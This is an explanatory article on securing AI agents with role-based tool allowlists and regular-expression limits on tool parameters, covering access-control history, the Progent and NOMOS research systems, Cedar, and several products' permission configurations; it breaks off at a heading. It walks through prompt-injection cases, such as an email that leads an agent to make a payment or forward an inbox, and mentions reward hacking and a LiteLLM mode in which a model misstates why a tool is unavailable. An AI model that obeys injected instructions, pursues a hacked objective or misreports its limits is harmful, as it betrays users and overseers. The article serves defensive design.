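# Tool allowlists by role and regular-expression limits on tool parameters for AI agents

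## Agents, tool calls and the principle of least privilege

A tool allowlist is a list of the operations an AI agent may request, and the program that runs the agent refuses all others. Developers can keep a separate list for each role, such as "analyst", and can use regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) to limit the values an agent puts into a request. An analyst agent might then have one tool that reads only .csv files in one folder and another that queries a database using only SELECT statements, which ordinarily read data without changing it. The technique applies access-control ideas from the 1970s and 1990s to software that chooses its own next step. Engineers disagree about how much to rely on it. Some would write the rules once for each role, some would write new rules for each task, and others would put the important limits in the operating system and the database.

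### How an agent acts

The word "agent" has had many rival definitions, 211 of which the programmer Simon Willison once gathered on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, does that work. The harness gives the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and values for its parameters. The harness reads the call, runs the matching code and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then writes either another call, which repeats the process, or a final answer, which ends it.

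In the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the core of a tool call is a small JSON object:

```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "/data/reports/sales.csv"
  }
}
```

The tool here is `read_file`, its one parameter is `path`, and the string after `path` is the value. When the model finishes writing this object, the harness has not yet read the file. It can still refuse the call and return an error message instead of the file's contents.

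The natural place for a check is between the model's request for a tool call and its execution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) organizes its review of 89 sources around this point. It treats the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that another component must decide whether to authorize. It includes reads as well as writes, since a read can expose private data. The review also cites a survey of public Model Context Protocol repositories, which found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and a growing share that take actions rather than look things up.

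### Why an agent may make a harmful call

The most ordinary cause is a mistake by the model, which can misread a request, pick the wrong folder or follow a bad plan. Human review does not reliably catch these mistakes. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) cites research on "convincingly wrong" plans, which look sound enough that even experts approve them.

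In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, a PDF or an email, in the hope that the model will follow them. (Security writers call this form indirect, to distinguish it from cases where a malicious user types the instructions.) It works because the harness puts tool results in the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Surapani and colleagues trace an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only restriction, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Every component has authenticated the one before it, but the user whose authority they are using never asked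 for a payment. Computer scientists call this pattern the confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf.

One defence is to have the model write its whole plan before it reads anything from outside, so that instructions hidden in that content cannot add a step. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this design but acknowledge that hidden instructions can still corrupt the data passed from one step to the next. If the plan is to summarize a web page and email the summary, an attacker who controls the page can influence what the email contains. Fixing the sequence of tools therefore does not determine the values passed to them.

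An agent may also pursue a goal of its own. Developers train models on measurable objectives that stand in for what they want, and a model can learn to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose, which is known as reward hacking. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue for placing the authorization decision outside the trained model. They rely on an existing survey of reward hacking and report no experiment of their own on this point, but their argument depends only on the premise that a model's objective may differ from its user's.

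A check on tool calls compares the tool's name and parameter values with a set of rules. If the rules forbid deleting a folder, the check refuses the request whether the model was confused, hijacked or scheming. This is useful because working out why a model made a call is much harder than reading the call. But the check also lets through any harmful call that fits the rules, whatever its cause.

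Instructions and training change what the model is likely to propose. Surapani and colleagues accept that training reduces the rate of unauthorized proposals and recommend it as a first filter. They object to relying on it alone, because it makes obedience likely but not certain and leaves no record of a decision that an auditor could inspect.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The case for such a check is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, two of which matter most here.

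Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes problems easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. An agent that only summarizes spreadsheets does not need a tool that sends email, and without that tool it cannot carry out an injected instruction to send one.

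Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. For an agent, the system must check every tool call before it reaches the tool. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority may have changed in the meantime. A harness with an "always allow" button has this problem.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" presents its design principles as warnings, so a violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design. The paper's example of an authority structure resembles the rules developers now write for AI agents. An airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while the boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. These rules limit both the operations each employee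 may perform and the values he may use in them.

### Roles, users and permissions

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs instead of people. This addresses two questions that least privilege leaves open: who works out what each job needs, and how an organization with thousands of employees keeps track of the answers. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) gives the example of a hospital, where a doctor may prescribe drugs but cannot pass that power to a nurse, and a pharmacist may dispense drugs but not prescribe them.

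They reduced the scheme to three rules. A user must have an active role before doing anything, an administrator must have authorized that user for the role, and the role's list must contain whatever the user tries to do. They wrote the last rule as

exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

where s is a subject (here, a user), t is a transaction, AR(s) is the subject's active role and TA(r) is the set of transactions that role r may carry out. In words, if s can execute t, then t is on the list for the active role of s. The arrow runs in one direction only. Being on the list is necessary but may not be enough, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn point out that this leaves room for further restrictions. Limits on parameters fit into that room.

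Their definition of a transaction includes both a procedure and the data it touches, so "read savings file" is a transaction and "read" alone is not. A tool called `read_file` is much closer to "read" alone. Putting it on a role's list grants the procedure without naming the data, and a pattern on the `path` parameter then specifies which data the role may read. Their banking example shows why the procedure matters too. A teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects an entry need the same read and write access to the same files. They differ in the programs they run and the values they write, so file permissions alone could not separate the two jobs.

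The standard vocabulary comes from *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996), by Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues. They define a user as a human being, although they remark that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". A role is a job function within an organization, with some understanding of the authority that goes with it. A permission is an approval of a particular kind of access to one or more objects. A user can have many roles and a role can have many users, and the same is true of roles and permissions. A user with several roles active at once has the permissions of all of them, so an agent that works as both analyst and administrator keeps its administrator permissions while doing analyst work.

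Sandhu and colleagues acknowledged that role-based access control supports least privilege but cannot enforce it, since a security officer can give a role far more permissions than it needs. They also placed control over sequences of operations outside the model. The approach still became standard practice, and according to NIST, the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked, it became an American national standard in 2004.

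Agent software was late to adopt the principle of least privilege. In September 2025, Del Rosario and colleagues wrote that CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, limited tools by task but did not yet implement roles. In their sketch of how roles might work, an agent with the role `DataReader` could use tools for reading and summarizing, but the system would reject any attempt to write or to send a message, even if the agent's plan included that step.

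### Allowlists, denylists and regular expressions

An allowlist permits an agent only the cases it names, while a denylist permits everything except the cases it names. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured permission over exclusion because somebody will always overlook something in a large system, and an omission from an allowlist is easier to notice. It makes a legitimate request fail, so the user complains and the error soon comes to light, whereas an omission from a denylist lets a bad request succeed, which nobody may notice during normal use.

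Listing tools is easy because an agent has a limited number of them. File paths and database queries are another matter, since there are far too many acceptable values to write out. A regular expression describes a whole set of strings in one line, and the notation needed here is small:

- A character class in square brackets stands for one character from a set. `[a-z]` is any lowercase letter, and `[a-z0-9_]` is a lowercase letter, a digit or an underscore.
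- A repetition sign applies to whatever comes just before it. `+` means one or more times, `*` means zero or more, and `{4}` means exactly four.
- A dot stands for almost any character, so a literal dot needs a backslash in front of it: `\.`

The pattern `/data/reports/[a-z0-9_]+\.csv` describes a file in the `/data/reports/` folder with a name that has only lowercase letters, digits and underscores before the `.csv` ending. The path in the JSON example fits the pattern, but a path that ends in `.txt` does not.

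The same pattern can give different results depending on how a program applies it. For example, `[0-9]{4}` describes four digits. A program that requires the whole value to match accepts "2026" but rejects "invoice 2026 draft", while a program that searches for a match anywhere in the value accepts both. Python provides `fullmatch` for the first operation and `search` for the second. In many other languages, programmers must mark the start and end of the value with `^` and `$` to match all of it. A rule that grants permission should match the whole value, because a search checks only part of the text. A denylist usually uses a search, because forbidden text is a reason to refuse wherever it appears.

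### Requests and effects

Developers sometimes call a tool allowlist with parameter patterns a sandbox because it confines the agent to a bounded set of actions. In the older, stricter sense of the word, a sandbox is a set of limits that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces on the files, network connections and processes a program can reach. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a common arrangement for agents that write code. The system runs the code in a temporary container (an isolated environment with its own view of the files), collects the output and destroys the container. If the code tries to delete files, it can damage only those inside the container.

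A check on tool calls examines each request before anything runs. It can distinguish an email to a colleague from an email to a stranger, but it relies on the tool doing what the request suggests, and Surapani and colleagues describe checks of this kind as blind to hidden side effects. An operating-system sandbox instead restricts effects, whatever request led to them. It can stop a program from deleting a directory, but it can't determine whether the user's task called for a particular email.

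### The levels at which privilege can be limited

Least privilege can apply to an agent in several places at once. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the limit covers | Example for an analyst agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | The tools that the model has descriptions of | The model receives no description of the email tool |
| Call | Whether the agent may use the chosen tool at this point | The harness refuses a call to delete a file |
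| Parameter | The path, query, recipient or amount in the call | Only .csv files in one folder |
| Data returned | How much of the result reaches the model | The harness removes a salary column |
| Delegation | The authority that a sub-agent receives | A helper that writes summaries gets no tool for writing to the database |

Tool allowlists by role restrict which tools an agent can call, and regular-expression limits restrict the parameter values it can pass. A role's allowlist can also control which tools are visible. The Model Context Protocol lets a server show each caller only the tools that its authorization covers, so the model does not see irrelevant options. Hiding a tool is weaker than refusing calls to it, because a model can still name a tool that nobody described to it, and only a check on the call itself will stop that request.

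A list of tool names alone gives only coarse control. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose proper permissions vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. Shortening the list helps little if each remaining tool can still reach everything, so parameter patterns are meant to limit what those tools can reach.

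## How a role's tool list and parameter patterns decide a call

Two roles at an imaginary company are enough to show how a check on tool calls reaches its decision. An analyst reads report files and queries a database, and a reporter emails colleagues. Their tool-call policy fits in a small table:

| Role | Tool | Parameter | The whole value must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | `read_file` | `path` | `reports/[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.csv` |
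| Analyst | `run_query` | `query` | `(?i)\s*SELECT\b[^;]*` |
| Reporter | `send_email` | `to` | `[a-z.]+@example\.com` |
| Reporter | `send_email` | `body` | (no limit) |

In the pattern on queries, `(?i)` ignores case, `\s*` accepts any amount of whitespace, and `\b` marks the edge of a word, so `SELECTED` does not count as `SELECT`. A leading `^` inside square brackets means "anything except", so `[^;]*` matches any run of text without a semicolon. The pattern excludes semicolons, which separate SQL statements, to keep a second statement from following the first.

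### The order of the check

The harness first identifies the role, which it must read from a source the model cannot write to. If the role were a parameter of the call, an injected instruction could change an analyst into an administrator. LiteLLM is a proxy through which applications reach models and tools. According to its *MCP Permission Management* documentation, an administrator attaches permissions to an access key, a team or an organization, so the credential on the request determines which permissions apply. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has named permission profiles that work much like roles. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, an administrator can list the profiles that users may select, which makes all other profiles unavailable, including any that a later version of Codex adds.

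Next the harness looks up the tool's name among the rules for that role. An analyst's call to `send_email` fails here, whatever the address.

If the tool is on the list, the harness tests the parameters. A rule matches only when all its conditions hold, so a rule with patterns for both the recipient and the subject line fails if either value doesn't match its pattern. The policy also has to specify what happens when the model leaves out a parameter, adds one that no rule mentions, or sends a number where the rule expects text. For an allow rule, the safe choice is to treat a missing value or one of the wrong type as a failed match.

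Some policies contain forbid rules as well as allow rules. Suppose the company's security officer forbids any query that contains the word "payroll". A query can match both that rule and the analyst's allow rule. Many systems check the forbid rules first and refuse a query that matches both. This lets the officer add an exception to an allow rule without rewriting its pattern.

If a call matches no rule, the default applies, which in an allowlist is refusal. The harness can then stop the agent, return an error message with the reason, or ask a person. Giving the reason lets the model try something else, but it also tells a hijacked agent which limit blocked it. Asking a person works only if someone is there. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an `ask_user` decision, and Google's *Policy engine* explains that the program treats it as a refusal when it runs without a user present.

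### Progent's grammar and algorithm

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, gave the check a formal definition. Progent is a framework that tests every tool call against a list of symbolic rules. Its grammar, slightly simplified, is:

```text
Policy     P  ::= a list of rules R
Rule       R  ::= E t when { e1, e2, ... }, fallback f
Effect     E  ::= allow | forbid
Condition  e  ::= v | p_i | p_i[n] | p_i.length
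                | e and e | e or e | not e | e op e
Operator   op ::= < | <= | = | in | match
Fallback   f  ::= terminate execution
                | request user inspection
                | return msg
```

Here t is the name of a tool, v is a constant value, p_i is the tool's i-th parameter and msg is a text message. The `match` operator applies a regular expression. The other operators cover limits for which a regular expression is a poor fit, such as an amount below 500 or a recipient from a fixed list. In this notation, and with `match` read as a test of the whole value, the analyst's policy has two rules:

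```text
allow read_file when { path match "reports/[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.csv" }
allow run_query when { query match "(?i)\s*SELECT\b[^;]*" }
```

To decide a call c, Progent works through four steps:

1. It keeps only the rules for the tool that c names.
2. It puts the forbid rules ahead of the allow rules.
3. It goes down the list, substituting the call's actual values into each rule's conditions, and stops at the first rule whose conditions all hold. If that rule is an allow rule, the result is c, unchanged. If it is a forbid rule, the result is the rule's fallback.
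4. If it reaches the end of the list, the result is a default fallback, which blocks the call.

In their experiments, Shi and colleagues mostly used the third kind of fallback. The harness returns a message explaining the refusal and suggesting that the agent try other tools or arguments and continue with the user's task. In their running example, an agent has to summarize a user's emails and post the summary on Slack, but one email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the forwarding call, and the agent reads the error, then posts the summary.

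The procedure turns a policy into a function. P(c) is what comes out when call c goes in, and it is either c itself or a fallback. The set of calls that the policy permits is therefore

A(P) = { c | P(c) = c }

A call belongs to A(P) exactly when at least one allow rule for its tool holds and no forbid rule does. Adding an allow rule can only enlarge the set, adding a forbid rule can only shrink it, and the order of the rules does not matter. For the analyst, A(P) consists of every `read_file` call with a matching path and every `run_query` call with a matching query. Policy P′ is at least as strict as P when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Shi and colleagues rely on that comparison when a language model rewrites the rules during a task.

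As roles are usually understood, an agent that is both analyst and reporter should have the permissions of both, A(P) ∪ A(Q). Joining the two lists of rules gives the same result only if neither contains a forbid rule. If the analyst's list forbids email to a certain address, the combined list blocks that email even if the reporter's list permits it. To get the union, the harness has to run the two policies separately and accept a call that either one permits.

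### Seven calls by an analyst

The table applies the analyst's policy to seven calls.

| Call | Value | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | `reports/q3.csv` | Permitted | The whole path matches |
| `read_file` | `payroll/salaries.csv` | Refused | The path does not begin with `reports/` |
| `run_query` | `SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales GROUP BY region` | Permitted | It begins with SELECT and has no semicolon |
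| `run_query` | `DELETE FROM sales WHERE year = 2019` | Refused | It does not begin with SELECT |
| `run_query` | `WITH t AS (SELECT region, SUM(amount) AS total FROM sales GROUP BY region) SELECT region FROM t WHERE total > 1000` | Refused | It begins with WITH, though it only reads |
| `send_email` | `jo.lee@example.com` | Refused | The tool is not on the analyst's list |
| `run_query` | `SELECT name, salary FROM payroll` | Permitted | It begins with SELECT and has no semicolon |

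A rule that checked only for the .csv extension would allow the second call and expose the salaries, because the payroll file is also a .csv file. The pattern therefore has to include the folder. The character class after the folder contains no slash or dot, so the file name cannot lead into another folder.

The WITH query is a false refusal, a legitimate call that the policy blocks. Analysts constantly use WITH to name an intermediate result. The damage may be small, because a capable model can put the inner query in brackets after FROM and try again if the error message includes the rule that queries must begin with SELECT. The semicolon rule also causes false refusals, since many people end a single statement with a semicolon. A policy author could permit one semicolon at the end. Permitting WITH safely is harder, because in some databases a WITH query can also change data, as can some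 queries that begin with SELECT.

A reporter could have sent the email, since `jo.lee@example.com` matches the reporter's pattern. The same pattern would wrongly block email to a colleague whose address contains a digit, as a new employee with a common name might have. Because the body is unrestricted, a permitted email can contain anything.

The last call is outside the analyst's job, but the policy permits it because the pattern doesn't restrict tables. The security officer's forbid rule on the word "payroll" would block this query, but it would also block a harmless one about the dates payroll runs. The rule wouldn't affect `read_file`, because each rule covers a single tool, so the officer would need another rule for files.

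### How products write the rules

Shi and colleagues implemented Progent's conditions in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing what a piece of JSON may contain. They chose it because model providers already format tool calls as JSON and because language models can write it without extra training. The condition on the analyst's path looks like this:

```json
{
  "path": {
    "type": "string",
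    "pattern": "^reports/[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\\.csv$"
  }
}
```

JSON needs two backslashes to represent one. The `^` and `$` are essential because the `pattern` keyword in JSON Schema searches for a match anywhere in the value. The `type` line matters too, since `pattern` doesn't restrict values that aren't strings. In a schema for a whole set of parameters, JSON Schema accepts missing parameters unless the schema lists them as required, and extra ones unless the schema forbids them. Janus, another agent policy engine that uses JSON Schema conditions, also gives examples of conditions that list the exact values allowed or set a minimum and maximum for a number. When only a few values are acceptable, a list of exact values is easier to get right than a regular expression.

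LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* puts the rules in a configuration file. Each rule names a tool and a decision, and the newer versions that LiteLLM documents add regular expressions for individual parameters. The reporter's rule would be:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: "reporter-mail"
    tool_name: "^send_email$"
    decision: "allow"
    allowed_param_patterns:
      "to[]": "^[a-z.]+@example\\.com$"
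default_action: "deny"
on_disallowed_action: "block"
```

The brackets in `to[]` apply the pattern to every address in a list. LiteLLM's example also has a pattern for `cc[]` and limits the subject line to 120 characters. These patterns cover only the parameters they name, so an author who restricts `to` also has to restrict every other field where the tool accepts a recipient. With `default_action` set to "allow", the same file becomes a denylist. With `on_disallowed_action` set to "rewrite" instead of "block", LiteLLM removes the forbidden tool and lets the conversation continue. In its example, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo, and the model, without its weather tool, replies that it has no real-time internet access. This reply hides the real reason, which is that an administrator forbade the tool.

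Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses wildcards where the other two use regular expressions. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a rule consists of a tool's name and an optional pattern in parentheses, and that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules. The analyst's file rule becomes `Read(/reports/*.csv)`. A single leading slash means the top of the project and a double slash means the top of the file system, and the two are easy to confuse. In a file pattern, `*` matches only within one folder, but in a shell command pattern it can match several arguments, so a rule meant for merging into a branch may also cover pushing to it.

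If a command line joins several commands, Claude Code requires a rule to match each of them separately. If a path is a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), Claude Code checks both the link and its target. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. The documented rules for tools on Model Context Protocol servers match only the tools' names. If `run_query` came from such a server, the limit to SELECT would have to go into a hook, a program the developer writes and Claude Code runs before the call. Anthropic also warns that patterns on the arguments of shell commands are fragile, because people can write the same command in many ways, and that file rules do not apply to a script that opens files itself.

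Allow rules in Claude Code mainly remove the need for approval. In its default mode, the agent can already read files in the folder where it started, so a rule that allows an analyst to read `reports/` does not block access to a neighbouring `payroll/` folder. The company would have to deny `payroll/` by name. It could not deny all reading and then allow `reports/`, because the deny rule would override the allow rule. When a call matches no rule, Claude Code asks the user in the default mode, refuses the call in `dontAsk` mode, and runs it in a mode that skips the checks. Anthropic recommends this last mode only inside isolated environments.

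Gemini CLI accepts real regular expressions, but it applies them to something unexpected. It turns all the parameters of a call into one string of JSON and searches that. A rule for the analyst's files, if the tool calls its parameter `path`, would be:

```toml
[[rule]]
toolName = "read_file"
argsPattern = '"path":"reports/[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.csv"'
decision = "allow"
priority = 100
```

The quotation marks inside the pattern now mark the start and end of the value, as `^` and `$` normally would. Google warns that `^` and `$` would refer to the whole JSON string. Patterns written for plain values can also change meaning in JSON. For example, a line break at the start of a query becomes a backslash and an "n", which `\s*` no longer matches. Regular-expression dialects also differ in what they accept, such as `(?i)` at the start of a pattern, which works in Python but not in JavaScript. A team that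 moves a policy from one product to another should therefore rerun its test calls.

When several rules match, Gemini CLI follows the one with the highest priority number, whether it allows or denies. This makes it easy to deny all reading except reports, by giving the denial a low number and the exception a high one. However, a deny rule can have no effect because a rule with a higher number overrides it. Janus also resolves conflicts by number, but it starts from the lowest and puts deny rules first only when the numbers are equal.

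Codex avoids some of the problems of matching text by comparing lists of arguments. OpenAI's *Rules* describes rules that give the first few arguments of a command, such as `["gh", "pr", "view"]` for viewing a proposed change on GitHub. The rule covers any command that begins with exactly those arguments, whatever follows. Codex splits a simple chain of commands, judges each part, and applies the strictest result. If the line contains variables, redirection or other advanced features, Codex leaves it whole, so a rule written for one of the commands inside does not match. These rules apply only to commands that are to run outside Codex's operating-system sandbox. A rule can also list example commands that should and should not match, and Codex tests the rule on them when it loads the file.

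Such tests are worth having because a broken rule does not always lead to a refusal. Waxell's *Tool Argument Schema Policy*, a comparable check on parameters, logs a warning if a schema is malformed and lets the call go ahead. Gemini CLI ignores an administrator's policy folder if ordinary users could write to it, which protects against forged rules but also disables the genuine ones. Google also advises against underscores in tool server names, because Gemini CLI can misread the name and rules for that server can then fail silently. In each case the policy looks correct on paper, and only a test call that should be refused will reveal the problem.

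### Where the check sits

A developer can build the check into the agent's own program as a library. Progent's library mode wraps each tool in a function that checks each call against the policy before running the tool, and Shi and colleagues provide ready-made versions for LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two common toolkits for building agents. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK is similar: rules decide the clear cases, and the developer's own function decides the rest. A library can cover every tool the agent has, including built-in ones, but it doesn't restrict another agent that reaches the same files or database without it. Installing it also requires changing the agent's code.

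A proxy doesn't require changes to the agent's code. In Progent's proxy mode, the user gives the agent new addresses for its model and tool servers so that the traffic passes through Progent. Shi and colleagues used this mode with an unmodified copy of OpenHands, a coding agent. But they acknowledge that the proxy cannot protect built-in tools, which run inside the agent and never contact a tool server. This may not matter for the analyst if both `read_file` and `run_query` come from servers, but it matters a lot for a coding agent such as Claude Code, whose tools for reading files, editing them and running shell commands are all built in.

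LiteLLM's tool-permission check sits between the agent and the model instead. It checks the model's reply before the agent receives it, and its sample rules include tools called `Bash` and `Read`. A proxy in this position can check every call in the replies that pass through it, whichever program will carry out the call. It can't check calls that the harness starts by itself, or calls from a model that the agent reaches by another route. LiteLLM also offers a gateway in front of tool servers. The gateway can scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions from an attacker when a server lists its tools, and check the arguments when the agent calls a tool.

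The tool server can also run the check, which then covers every call to that tool, including calls from agents that use neither a library nor a proxy. However, the server has no information about the agent's other tools, and it can identify the role only from the credential sent with the call. If every agent connects to the database with the same password, the server cannot distinguish the analyst role from the reporter role.

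Complete mediation may therefore require more than one of these checks, all of which examine requests rather than effects. According to 2026 guidance from the University of Vermont, the kernel separately enforces a sandbox on Claude Code's shell commands and every process they start.

### Combining an organization's policy with a narrower one

Organizations usually want some limits to hold for every agent, whatever its role. Progent calls these generic policies. People write them by hand, they stay fixed while the agent runs, and they take priority over narrower ones. Shi and colleagues combine a generic policy G with a lower-priority policy P by having the harness apply G first. If a rule in G forbids or allows the call, that decision is final. The harness applies P only if G has no matching rule. With more layers, the harness repeats this procedure from the top down.

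Suppose the company's policy G forbids reading anything in `payroll/`, allows reading anything in `reports/`, and has no rule about queries. The analyst's policy is P. A call to read `payroll/salaries.csv` fails at once, whatever P contains. The SELECT that totals sales by region matches no rule in G, so the harness checks P, which permits it. A call to read `reports/notes.txt` succeeds even though the analyst's pattern accepts only .csv files, because G allows the call and the harness never checks that pattern.

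If F(G) stands for the calls that G expressly forbids, the combined policy permits

A(G, P) = A(G) ∪ (A(P) \ F(G))

that is, everything G allows, plus whatever P allows and G does not forbid. The lower policy can add calls on which G has no rule, but it cannot narrow what G allows. This sits awkwardly with the guarantee that Shi and colleagues state, A(G, P) ⊆ A(G), according to which the combination never permits more than G does. By their own definition of A, the sales query lies outside A(G), since G alone would refuse it by default, and yet the combination permits it. The guarantee holds if "allowed by G" means "not expressly forbidden by G". What the procedure does secure is that nothing lower down can undo a prohibition.

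An organization that layers policies this way should use the top layer mainly for prohibitions and add allow rules there only for calls that every role may make. Shi and colleagues did roughly that in one of their tests, with a generic policy that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for all tasks. If the company wants the analyst's policy to narrow everything G allows, it can require both policies to permit a call, so the permitted calls are A(G) ∩ A(P). G then needs an allow rule for queries too, or the analyst cannot run any.

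Products differ most in how they combine rules from different sources. In Claude Code, a denial at any level is final, so users can add restrictions but can't override the company's prohibitions. An administrator can also turn off everyone else's rules. Augment Code's coding agent works similarly. Within one file, the first matching rule applies, and across files, the strictest decision applies. Gemini CLI ranks each rule by adding a whole number for its source to the rule's own priority, from 0 to 999, divided by 1,000. The fraction is always less than 1 and administrators have a higher whole number than users, so an administrator's rule always outranks a user's. This applies to permissions as well as prohibitions, so a user can't deny what the administrator has expressly allowed.

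Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, for an agent that runs cloud-management commands, lets only the global level deny anything. The levels below it, for a particular agent or a single conversation, can add any permission the global level doesn't deny, and these permissions override global rules that require approval. A company that used this scheme for the analyst would have to keep the global permissions small and let each role add the tools it needs, because a role couldn't remove permissions granted globally.

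## The case for fixed rules written for each role

The simplest way to run such a check is to write one policy per role and leave it unchanged while the agent works. Every analyst agent follows the same rules, whatever task a user gives it. Supporters argue that a fixed rule allows or blocks the same calls whatever the model has read. They add that people can inspect the rules, test them before release and change them without retraining a model, and that checking a call takes almost no computation.

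### The same verdict every time

Prompt injection can lead the analyst to request an email to a stranger, but it can't add `send_email` to the analyst's allowlist. A second language model acting as a guard offers less assurance, because it may read the attacker's text too and its answers can vary. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tested coding agents and found evidence that this variability leads to inconsistent security outcomes. Gore also packaged tool restrictions with other controls so that a developer could install them all with one command. The packaged controls worked as well as controls installed directly on Claude Code and Codex, though the 23 tests only checked whether each control worked at all.

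Some systems come with proofs of how they decide requests. One is Cedar, an access policy language developed at Amazon Web Services for cloud applications. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) used a program that checks mathematical proofs to show that Cedar refuses every request that no permit policy covers, and that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. Cedar makes the same decision each time it gets the same request, policies and data. But an attacker who can change the data it looks up can change the decision without changing a policy.

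### Rules that people can read and test

Cutler and colleagues argue that access checks scattered through an application's code are hard to write correctly, that an auditor has to read the program to find out who can do what, and that adding a role means editing code in several places. A separate policy file avoids much of this. An auditor can read the analyst's two rules in a minute, and an administrator can compare this month's version with last month's.

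Cedar can also compare two versions of a policy automatically. It translates both into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for a request that one version permits and the other refuses. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a to-do list application lets all users create lists and view their own, but forbids interns from creating any. When an engineer merges the two rules into one, the solver finds an intern who could view his own lists under the old policy but can't under the new one, so the engineer can fix the mistake before it affects any interns. The designers limited the language so that this analysis always finishes, misses no differences and raises no false alarms. On their example applications, encoding and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

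Tools that check policies for errors help only if someone uses them. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error during evaluation, so a forbid policy with such an error does not block the request. Cedar's validator catches most of these errors in advance, but Cedar's operator reference describes validation as optional.

### Cedar's wildcard

Supporters of fixed rules disagree about regular expressions. Cedar doesn't include them. Its `like` operator compares a string with a pattern, which Cedar's source code limits to literal characters and the wildcard `*`.

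Cedar's *Security requirement* gives two reasons for leaving out operators that format or transform strings. These operators interfere with automated reasoning about policies, and policy authors may be outside customers, who shouldn't each have to work out the right formatting rules. The document doesn't name regular expressions, so applying its reasons to them is an inference, though a natural one for a language built around automated analysis.

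With `like`, the analyst's path pattern would become `reports/*.csv`, which can't exclude slashes from the file name as the regular expression did. Cedar's documentation recommends that the application put values into a standard form and split them into parts before the check. For the analyst, the harness would work out which file the path refers to and pass the folder and file type separately:

```text
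permit (
  principal in Role::"analyst",
  action == Action::"read_file",
  resource
) when {
  context.folder == "reports" &&
  context.extension == "csv"
};
```

The rule is now easy to read and analyse, but the code that prepares the values must be correct. Other designers keep regular expressions. Open Policy Agent's *Regular Expressions* recommends them for testing text in policies and uses RE2, a matching standard chosen for its safety and speed.

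### Compiling a written policy with NOMOS

Many organizations already have rules in prose, such as an airline's conditions for changing a booking. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns such a document into a fixed set of rules for an agent. The authors work for a company, Corners, and have not released the program, but they printed the rules it enforced. The compiler has four passes:

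1. Parse: ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. Extract: a language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps only rules that a majority of the runs support.
3. Resolve: ordinary code compares each candidate with the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects the ones that can't work.
4. Materialize: the compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

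For example, NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that forbids the flight-change tool when the reservation is in basic economy. The condition is a named test that code runs, so NOMOS uses no patterns on parameters.

The third pass matters because the model's rules were often unusable. A shop's policy required agents to authenticate each customer first, and the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until then. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule. Another candidate required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of 79 airline candidates and 13% of 53 retail candidates. Merging duplicates left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. When Yu and colleagues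 switched off all the checks on a separate batch of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

A rule can pass these checks and still misstate the business's policy. NOMOS therefore replays the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent had no such rules, and counts how often each rule would have refused a call in a conversation that ended well. In a telecom test, one clause required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned it into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The replay exposed the error because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

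Once the agent is running, the check (called a gate in the paper) uses only tool results and the user's own messages to make decisions. It ignores the agent's claims, so an injected statement that "the user has approved this transfer" does not change its decision.

### What NOMOS achieved

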